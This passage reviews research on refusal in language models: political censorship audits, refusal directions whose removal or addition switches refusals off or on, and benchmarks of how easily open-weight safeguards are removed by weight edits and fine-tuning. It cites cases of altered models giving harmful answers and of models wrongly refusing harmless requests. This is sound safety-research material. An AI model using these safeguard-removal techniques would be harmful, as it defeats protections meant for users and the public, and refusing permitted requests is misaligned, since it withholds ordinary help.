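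Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, ran nine open-weight models locally, which avoids company filters. Four of them, including Microsoft's Phi-4, refused none of 32 English questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, but refused between two and four of 16 questions in Chinese. For a single model, this could easily be chance. If three refusals fell at random among the 16 Chinese questions and the 16 matching English ones, all three would be in Chinese about 11% of the time. It is more convincing that four models differed in the same direction, but Phi-4's result shows that refusals changing with language is not unique to models from Chinese developers.

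Small tests can be very misleading. In the same paper, a test with eight pairs of questions suggested that Kimi K2 censored Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than comparable Western ones. A larger screen with 32 pairs found a difference of nine points.

Counting refusals also misses other forms of censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected, for instance by directing the user to official channels, in 23% of political answers, compared with only 2% in English. Counting only refusals would have made the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

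Frank found an even clearer example in Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-8B refused four of the 16 Chinese questions. The newer Qwen3.5-9B refused none, but its answers scored 5 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (closest to the Chinese government's account). Both models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. Rager and colleagues' crawler records only refusals, so it would miss a topic on which a model always gives the official account.

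A single AI judge produced these scores, and in a related test AI judges reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters. Human reviewers did find the same behaviour in an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which used official framing in 94% of its replies in Chinese. They found none in GLM-4-9B, whose developer, Zhipu, is also Chinese.

Russian models show a similar focus on domestic politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, most often about political figures born in Russia. But some replies across the study counted as refusals only because the model had no information about the person.

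### Explaining a missing answer

A model may fail to give a fact because its pre-training data did not contain it, or because the developer trained the model to refuse the question or give an official account instead. An auditor may be unable to tell which happened from one reply, but further tests should give different results depending on the cause.

| Test | Fact absent from pre-training | Trained to refuse | Trained to give an official account |
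|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question many times | The correct answer appears only by luck | Mostly refusals, perhaps some correct answers | Mostly similar official answers, perhaps some correct ones |
| Ask the base model | It also lacks the fact | It can often supply the fact | It can often supply the fact |
| Search the post-training data | No relevant examples needed | Refusals on this or related topics | Official answers on this or related topics |

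*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides good evidence that some Qwen3 models had learned facts that their answers usually left out. The researchers asked two open-weight models 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, ten times each. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. They could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects. Models that lacked the knowledge would not do either. The researchers chose questions that often drew false answers, so the study doesn't show how common such answers are in ordinary use.

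Other wrong answers are harder to explain. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist. The developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject, or the model may have had too little information to answer correctly.

Censorship can cause information to be missing from training data. Decades of online censorship have removed many accounts of protests from the Chinese web, and Chinese rules require developers to ensure that their training data is lawful. Pan and Xu looked for the effect of training data by comparing models' answers in Chinese and English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Training data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two groups, though facts missing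 from a model's data in both languages would not show up in this comparison.

Official accounts can also come from pre-training. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese media in CulturaX, an open training dataset, but reports no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately manipulated American models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used a classifier that recognised sanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports signs of censorship in every model tested. If pre-training is the source, the base model should already favour the official account. A large change between the base and finished models suggests post-training.

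Developers do not always release the base model, and base models can themselves refuse some requests. Even a clear difference between the two versions would not show what the developer intended. A model can extend refusals to topics its developer never chose, and Rager and colleagues acknowledge that telling this apart from deliberate training requires the training data. An auditor can look up the examples in Tulu's training data. DeepSeek has not published its distillation data, so outsiders can't check whether someone chose to include the political refusals or failed to remove them.

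## How refusal is represented inside a model

To study what happens inside a model when it refuses, researchers compare its activations across requests, then change them to see whether the refusals disappear. This measures what a refusal depends on inside the model, which a list of refused topics doesn't show, and how small a change can defeat it.

### A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests

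Most of this research builds on an experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024). The experiment used 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Developers have since replaced them all with newer models.

The team took 128 harmful requests from public safety tests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. One of the harmful requests was for help with cheating in online exams, and one of the harmless ones was for a Memorial Day speech. For each set, they averaged the model's activations at a given point in the residual stream and subtracted one average from the other. If a(x) is the activation for request x, H the harmful set and B the harmless set, the difference in means is

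$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x)$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies between individual requests, such as their exact subjects, and keeps what differs consistently between the two sets. Dividing r by its length gives the unit direction r̂, which has length 1.

Suppose the stream held only two numbers per token, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8).

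Now take a new request with the activation (2, 4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4, which is how far the activation extends along the direction. Removing that component means subtracting 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.64, 3.52), which leaves (−0.64, 0.48). What remains is perpendicular to the refusal direction. In general, removal replaces an activation a with

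$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Adding the direction does the reverse. Adding (3, 4) to the average harmless activation, (1, −1), gives (4, 3), so the activation for a typical harmless request now matches that for a typical harmful one.

### Why the causal claim needs two tests

The difference in means shows only a correlation with refusal. The two sets of requests differ in subject and style as well as in whether the model refuses them, and a model may represent a difference that has no effect on its output.

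*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) studies text models to which developers had attached a speech component. At an early layer of one model, the activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction at that layer had about one-seventieth of the effect of removing it at a middle layer.

Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the direction on requests they had not used to find it. They first removed it while the models processed 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test covering ten subjects such as fraud and disinformation. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe replies. The researchers then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those.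 Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Each test alone has an obvious alternative explanation. Removing a direction could stop refusals simply by damaging the model. Adding a direction could cause refusals by pushing the activations far outside their normal range, where the model gives a stock reply. But damage wouldn't explain why adding the same direction makes the model refuse more often, and a stock reply to abnormal activations wouldn't explain why the model answers fluently when the direction is removed.

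A smaller experiment suggests that the direction also matters when nobody edits the activations. Some strings of apparently meaningless text make a model answer a harmful request when a user adds them to the end. The experiment tested only one such string on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The string sharply reduced how strongly the direction appeared in the activations, while random strings of the same length did not.

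Anyone with the weights can also make the removal permanent, so that the altered copy behaves this way for every request.

The two tests do not show whether this is the only direction that controls refusal, or what it represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, and acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or might not represent anything with a simple name.

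### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The results also depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. Arditi and colleagues searched each reply for any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and had Llama Guard 2, an older Meta guardrail model, judge whether the reply was safe.

The two scores can disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model replied that it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Another, asked how to make a bomb, gave something close to a bath bomb recipe. Phrase matching counts both replies as lost refusals, although neither is harmful. It can also count a harmful reply as a refusal. An altered Qwen 72B wrote that it could not help with breaking into a facility and then outlined a way to do it.

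*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scoring with human labels on replies to XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. WildGuard, a purpose-built classifier, agreed with the human label on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. Both figures are probably too high, because the comparison left out the 49 of 450 replies on which the annotators disagreed. Phrase matching's error rate of about 10% matters little when refusals fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero, but it could easily hide a difference of a few points between the refusal rates produced by two directions.

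Foo and Lee avoided scoring whole replies in most of their tests. They measured the probability of the first token instead, since refusals tend to begin with words like "I'm" and compliant answers with words like "Sure". Their refusal margin is

$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

where R and C are the sets of refusing and complying openers, and z is the score the model gives each token before it converts the scores into probabilities. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at a middle layer lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Before the change, refusing openers were typically about 940 times as likely as complying ones. Afterwards they were slightly less likely.

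This measure is precise, but it doesn't always predict what the model writes. The removal lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in four models. It turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. One likely reason is that Ultravox and DeSTA began with higher margins. Subtracting the average drops leaves margins of about 5.4 and 2.2, which still favour refusal. Foo and Lee caution that the starting margins and the drops come from separate runs, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

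### Random directions and better-matched requests

Foo and Lee removed random directions to test whether the effect was specific to the difference in means. This changed Qwen2.5-Omni's margin by at most 0.02, compared with 7.10 for removing the refusal direction. They also removed the refusal direction and then put back each request's original value along it, a single number per request. This restored 95% of the lost margin on average, while doing the same with a random direction restored nothing.

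However, a random direction is a weak control, because removing it barely changes the activation. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token, so a random direction accounts on average for only 1/3,584 of an activation's squared length.

The direction's effect shrank in a harder test, which changed the comparison requests. Foo and Lee had a synthetic voice read 588 harmful requests aloud, and paired each with a harmless request on a related subject. A request to write malware might be paired with a question about how security teams contain it. The harmless requests were generated from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so the direction could partly reflect this difference in form. When Foo and Lee recomputed it using natural harmless requests from XSTest, its effect fell from 7.10 to 1.79. That is still far more than the effect of a random direction or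 of the same test at an early layer, but most of the original effect may have come from how the requests were written.

The same concern applies to the 2024 experiment, because Alpaca's instructions differ from the harmful requests in both subject and style. The removal test would still show that the models' refusals depend on something along that direction, but it would be less clear that this is harmfulness or refusal itself.

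### What else changes when refusals disappear

If a direction is used only for refusal, removing it should not affect a model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues found that this was nearly true. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most differences in the other models could be due to chance, but Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, and Yi 34B also scored lower on two tests.

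The exception was TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. All 13 models scored lower on it after the change, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories or stereotypes, where answering truthfully can resemble refusing. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found other directions that control refusal but lower TruthfulQA scores about 40% less. Part of the loss therefore comes from the choice of direction rather than from the absence of refusals.

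The system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's conversation, made a much larger difference in some models. Arditi and colleagues tested six models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another publicly available safety test. The table shows how many requests led to harmful answers.

| Model | Unaltered, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
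|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. Giving Llama-2's prompt to the altered Qwen models did little to prevent harmful answers. The harmful-answer rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. Across 12 different system prompts, this rate had a standard deviation of 23.3 points for Llama-2 7B and 5.9 for Qwen 7B. Llama-2 models seem to follow such instructions more closely than Qwen models do, perhaps through computation that does not depend on the removed direction.

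An auditor who used only the default prompt would conclude that Llama-2 70B had kept nearly all of its safeguard. For a model with public weights, the last column is more relevant, because whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt.

### Different kinds of refusal

As the crawl of Tulu showed, models also decline requests that aren't dangerous. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy. Four concerned requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human. The last was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

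Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for help with crimes and for incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.40. Typical pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Recomputing a direction from different requests of the same kind usually gave a similarity above 0.97, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

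The middling similarities are weaker evidence of a shared refusal component than they appear, because Joad and colleagues used the same pool of harmless requests for ten of the directions. If the averages for harmless requests, crime requests and incomplete requests were the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two refusal directions would both start at the harmless corner and be 60 degrees apart, which is a similarity of 0.5. Three averages with nothing special in common could therefore produce the typical similarities.

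Adding the directions gave more direct evidence, because any of the 11 made the models refuse more often, including when the requests were harmless. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led to replies about not being a person, and the one from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses.

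That conclusion rests partly on settings at which the models refused almost everything, which would hide any differences between the directions. At an intermediate strength in Gemma, the directions were not interchangeable. All 11 led the model to refuse 91% to 99% of harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction.

Removing directions separated safety refusals from other refusals more clearly. After the researchers removed one safety-related direction from Gemma, it still refused between 34% and 45% of the requests in each of the four non-safety groups, but at most 15% in any safety group. Some of the remaining refusals may not need a refusal mechanism because the model cannot do what was asked, as when a user requests a transcript but attaches no recording.

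Directions computed from a single kind of refusal often failed even on related requests. In Gemma, the hate speech direction removed fewer than 1% of refusals across all the safety groups combined. This isn't evidence that different kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms, because the direction also failed on hate speech requests. In the main text, a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. But according to the appendix, those are the best results from several selections of requests, and an even mixture of the 11 kinds averaged only 46%, 38% and 35%, respectively. The different kinds of refusal probably share a component, but the estimate of its importance depends heavily on which requests the researchers chose.

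Joad and colleagues also looked for the shared component with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, here one of 16,384. For each kind of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that most distinguished it from ordinary answers, and about 880 features appeared on all 11 lists. But only about 90 features are active at a time in a dictionary of this size for Gemma, so the lists probably include many features that have little to do with refusal, which could inflate the overlap.

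### When a refusal becomes a deflection

Besides refusing or complying, a model may change the subject or give a vague reply. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B using requests for harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons, and requests for information about the model itself, such as its system prompt. The directions that separated each kind of request from ordinary questions were about 75 degrees apart.

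Using the ordinary questions as a common reference point raises the triangle problem again. Khindkar and Povarova therefore also separated harmful requests directly from questions about the model, and found that the two occupied different regions of activation space.

They then removed the autoencoder features most closely aligned with one direction at a time. Removing the features linked to harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the features linked to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while harmful requests were still refused 95% of the time. Removing random features made no difference.

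But the drop to 35% depends on the scoring method. It comes from a program that looks for characteristic phrases. An AI judge gave a very different result for the same questions about the model:

| | Refused | Deflected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| After removal | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The judge still classified 90% of the replies as refusals or deflections. The model had mostly stopped using standard refusal phrases but revealed little more. This change occurred only on questions about the model, and each category had at most 20 test requests, so it amounts to a handful of replies.

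Adding a direction changed the wording of refusals more reliably than removing one. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction to questions about the model that it already refused. The model still refused most of them, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding a random direction of the same size produced between 1.13 and 2.16, which is a fairer control than removing a random direction because both changes were equally large. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect, as adding the direction from questions about the model to harmful requests raised phrases like "as an AI" in the refusals from only 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

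### Several directions for the same refusals

Even for harmful requests alone, directions other than the difference in means can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used optimisation, rather than averaging activations, to find directions that reduced refusals when removed and caused them when added.

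The researchers found regions of refusal directions, called concept cones, in every model they tested. A two-dimensional cone contains every combination of two perpendicular directions that uses no negative amount of either. If the two directions are the axes of a graph, the cone is the upper right quarter. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions, though some directions in the larger cones worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

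Perpendicular directions may still be parts of one mechanism. Suppose the stream holds (2, 3) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, which gives (2, 5). If we remove the first direction beforehand, the stream holds (0, 3) and the layer adds 0, so the second number ends at 3 instead of 5. Similarly, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

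They therefore set a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still affected refusals much more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once weakened refusals more than removing one.

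This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one part of the computation, but it is less certain that the parts are distinct. The researchers used the original difference-in-means direction to generate the target replies for every search, so they trained each new direction to imitate the same effect. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

An optimiser might also find directions that influence the model when edited but play no part in its ordinary behaviour. To check this, the team searched for text that would weaken one of the new directions when added to a request. The text they found led to harmful answers 36% of the time. However, the search also rewarded text that made the model begin with a compliant reply, so some of the harmful answers may have resulted from that rather than from weakening the direction.

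An auditor who stops a model's refusals by removing one direction has shown that the safeguard is fragile. If the refusals continue, the result is less informative, because removing a different direction might still have stopped them. This is one reason tampering benchmarks use several kinds of attack.

### Harmfulness as distinct from refusal

In the 2024 experiment, the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

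In Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model answered resembled the ones it refused. Chat software adds markers after the request to show where the user's turn ends. At the last of these markers, activations grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Removing the markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and by 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models.

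Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction added. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other models.

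To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A harmless request should get a "No", and making it seem harmful should change the reply to "Certainly".

| Direction added to a harmless request | Reply to the request | Reply when asked whether it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually an answer | "No" |
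| Harmfulness | More refusals | More often "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals | Still mostly "No" |

In the last column, the harmfulness direction made a positive word more likely, so it can't just promote negative words. It also led to refusals, so it can't just promote agreement either. The refusal direction pushed replies towards words of refusal in both cases. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests again changed the model's judgement, but subtracting the refusal direction generally did not.

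Distinguishing the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal also helps to explain how different attacks work. Some attacks reduced the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the request register as harmless. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal, so some defences could use it to screen requests. Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal signal also changed little, which is surprising if it controls refusals. Fine-tuning may mainly change how later layers respond to that signal.

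The experiment doesn't show how the two signals arise. Joad and colleagues cite *Base LLMs refuse too* as evidence that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. If so, post-training may strengthen something pre-training has already produced. Olmo 3's public checkpoints would let researchers measure both signals after each stage of training.

### Which findings conflict

In the 2024 result, each of the 13 models had one direction whose removal was enough to stop most refusals of harmful requests. Nothing in the later work contradicts this, although the Llama-2 results show that it can depend on the system prompt. The cones and independent directions are good evidence against the stronger claim that refusal has only one direction. A model can have more than one direction whose removal is enough to stop most refusals, just as a lamp wired through two switches in series goes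 out when either one is open.

Separating harmfulness from refusal resolves another apparent contradiction. Arditi and colleagues found that a string of meaningless text suppressed their refusal direction, whereas an earlier team had reported that such strings left a model's representation of harmfulness largely intact. Both could be right if the two teams measured different signals, and Zhao and colleagues did find cases in which only the refusal signal fell.

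Zhao and colleagues also report that refusal directions are similar across kinds of risk, while Joad and colleagues found clearly different directions. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of requests. All of the risks Zhao and colleagues studied involve harm, and Joad and colleagues also found that most directions for harmful requests were fairly close to one another. The widest gaps they found were between safety refusals and other kinds of refusal.

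The findings on harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses are harder to reconcile. If the activations just before a reply mainly reflect refusal, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, then wrongly refused requests should differ from answered ones along the usual refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found that in Gemma, the direction separating wrongly refused requests from answered ones was nearly perpendicular to the usual one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10. In Gemma, the usual direction may therefore reflect harmfulness more than refusal. But the similarity rose to 0.39 when they based the usual direction on XSTest, and their estimates for wrongly refused requests were less stable than the others. Zhao and colleagues did not test Gemma, so the findings may conflict because the models differ.

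## Measuring whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

If removing one direction from a model's activations can stop most of its refusals, a safety test of the released model measures behavior that users can switch off. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, for example, the released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology. The copy scored above 20%, the company's approximate baseline for human experts.

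Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe these tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. This refusal rate shows how the model behaves for ordinary users, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who alters it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tests of altered versions. They knew of only one frontier model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

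### What a worst-case test has to cover

A user can tamper with a model by changing its activations while it runs, by editing its weights directly, or by training it further, which usually changes many weights. Further training can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, so a company that adapts a model for its own work may publish a less safe version without meaning to. Filters that run alongside a model don't protect against tampering, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

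A worst-case test has to measure both how often the altered model complies with harmful requests and how much of its ability remains. The compliance rate alone can be misleading, because a crude change may produce a model that complies with every request but has little ability left.

The test should also measure the resources the change requires, which is harder. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers use different measures, such as tokens, training steps, computing power or effort, so their results are difficult to compare. Developers of defences often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other teams test the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that lasts that long may still be a very small obstacle.

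How much the difficulty of tampering matters depends on who is attempting it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. But once a professional team publishes an altered copy, an ordinary user only has to download it, so the difficulty of tampering is mainly a barrier to the first person who does it.

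### TamperBench

Teams that propose defences have tended to choose their own attacks and measures, which makes the defences hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 models against the same nine attacks. Eight of the attacks train the model further, including two that use harmless data to imitate accidental damage. The ninth changes the model's activations.

The 21 models are eight from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, six from Meta's Llama 3 family, two from Mistral, and five copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. None has more than 8 billion weights. The University of Waterloo's press statement about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls them 21 leading models. That description is generous, because the models are small and six of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

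An attack can fail because the tester chose poor settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore had a program try 40 combinations of settings for every pair of model and attack, or 360 trials per model. From each set of 40, they report the most harmful result among trials in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model that scores 45% before tampering must still score at least 40.5% afterward. If one trial produces a harmfulness score of 0.90 but leaves the model with 20% on MMLU-Pro, and another produces 0.84 and leaves it with 42%, they report 0.84.

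Without this limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that weak would probably be of little use to anyone planning harm.

Harmfulness here means the score from StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1. To score high, a reply must be specific and convincing as well as compliant.

Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74 without exceeding the limit on lost ability. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90 under the most effective attack on each. They also averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious attacks, so an attacker would not have needed to find the best one. The change to activations had a comparatively mild effect on models of this size. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less than malicious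 training.

Post-training had opposite effects in the Qwen3 and Llama families. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had a harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. In the Llama family, the instruction-tuned models usually ended up more harmful than the base models, particularly at the smallest size. After tampering, they refused about as often as the base models, but their harmful answers were better written. The score depends on both whether a model complies and how well it answers, so a model can do worse on this safety test because its developer made it more competent.

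None of the five defences solved the problem. CRL, which separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests, left the worst-case score at 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered it to 0.76 but also reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro. Even before tampering, the TAR model scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues traced 8 points of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

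They also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others made the Llama models far less capable without making them much safer.

Tuning the defences helped only when the attack was much weaker. When the attack used less training and few harmful examples, a tuned defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above for both defences in this test, on all three models and with or without tuning, so a developer who tested only the weaker attack would have overestimated the protection.

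The scores are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. The team measured ability on 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about four points either way, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss the benchmark allows. Asking the same questions before and after tampering reduces the error, but some trials will still have landed on the wrong side of the limit by chance. Taking the best of 40 noisy trials also slightly inflates the reported harmfulness. These errors don't threaten the main finding, but they are a reason to ignore gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between models.

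Model size is a more important limit. In preliminary tests with fewer trials and only one or two attacks, the larger models were no harder to tamper with than the smaller ones. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 under an attack that brought Qwen3-8B to 0.81, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. The study also concentrates on defences that preserve refusals, and leaves out models whose developers filtered dangerous knowledge from the training data.

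### The safety gap

TamperBench limits how much general ability a model may lose, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows about dangerous subjects. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine that knowledge with compliance in a single number. Their "effective dangerous capability" is

$$E = A \times C$$

where A is the model's accuracy on questions related to dangerous knowledge and C is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is E after someone removes the safeguards minus E before.

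Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly when it doesn't refuse, but refuses 95% of the time. A user gets correct answers to only 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%, of the questions. After tampering, the model's accuracy when it doesn't refuse is 68% and it refuses 5% of the time, so the user gets correct answers to 0.68 × 0.95, or 64.6%. Tampering raises the share of correct answers by 61.1 percentage points, even though the model's underlying accuracy falls slightly.

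Multiplying the two figures assumes that whether a model refuses a question is unrelated to whether it knows the answer. This assumption hardly matters when compliance is close to 0% or 100%. In the example, the true share available could be anywhere from 0% to 5% before tampering and from 63% to 68% afterwards, so the difference is between 58 and 68 percentage points. The assumption matters much more when compliance is in the middle of the range. If a model knows 60% of the answers and complies half the time, the product is 30%, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

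The toolkit's definition also differs from the example because it measures accuracy and compliance on different questions, so E is not the percentage of dangerous questions that the model answered correctly. Accuracy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a collection of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. The program takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal cannot lower the score. Compliance comes from more than 1,100 open-ended requests, written by a language model, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The toolkit has no reference answers to these requests, so it never checks whether a compliant reply is correct.

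*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the project, describes the compliance requests as WMDP questions rewritten in open-ended form. That would link the two measures more closely. The longer paper's description is more detailed and probably more reliable.

The team tested five Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by further training and, for all but the largest model, by editing the weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and tampering barely changed it. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests, and the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception because it complied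 much more often than the others before anyone altered it. Its compliance therefore rose less, but that doesn't make it safer, so an auditor should report the compliance rates before and after tampering as well as the difference.

In both families, the gap grew with model size, probably mostly because larger models answer more questions correctly. If tampering made every Llama model comply with 95% of requests, that difference alone would raise E from 0.52 for the smallest model to 0.81 for the largest. In the released models, refusals kept E below 0.05 at every size, with the one exception. A developer who tested only released versions could therefore conclude that larger models are no more dangerous than small ones.

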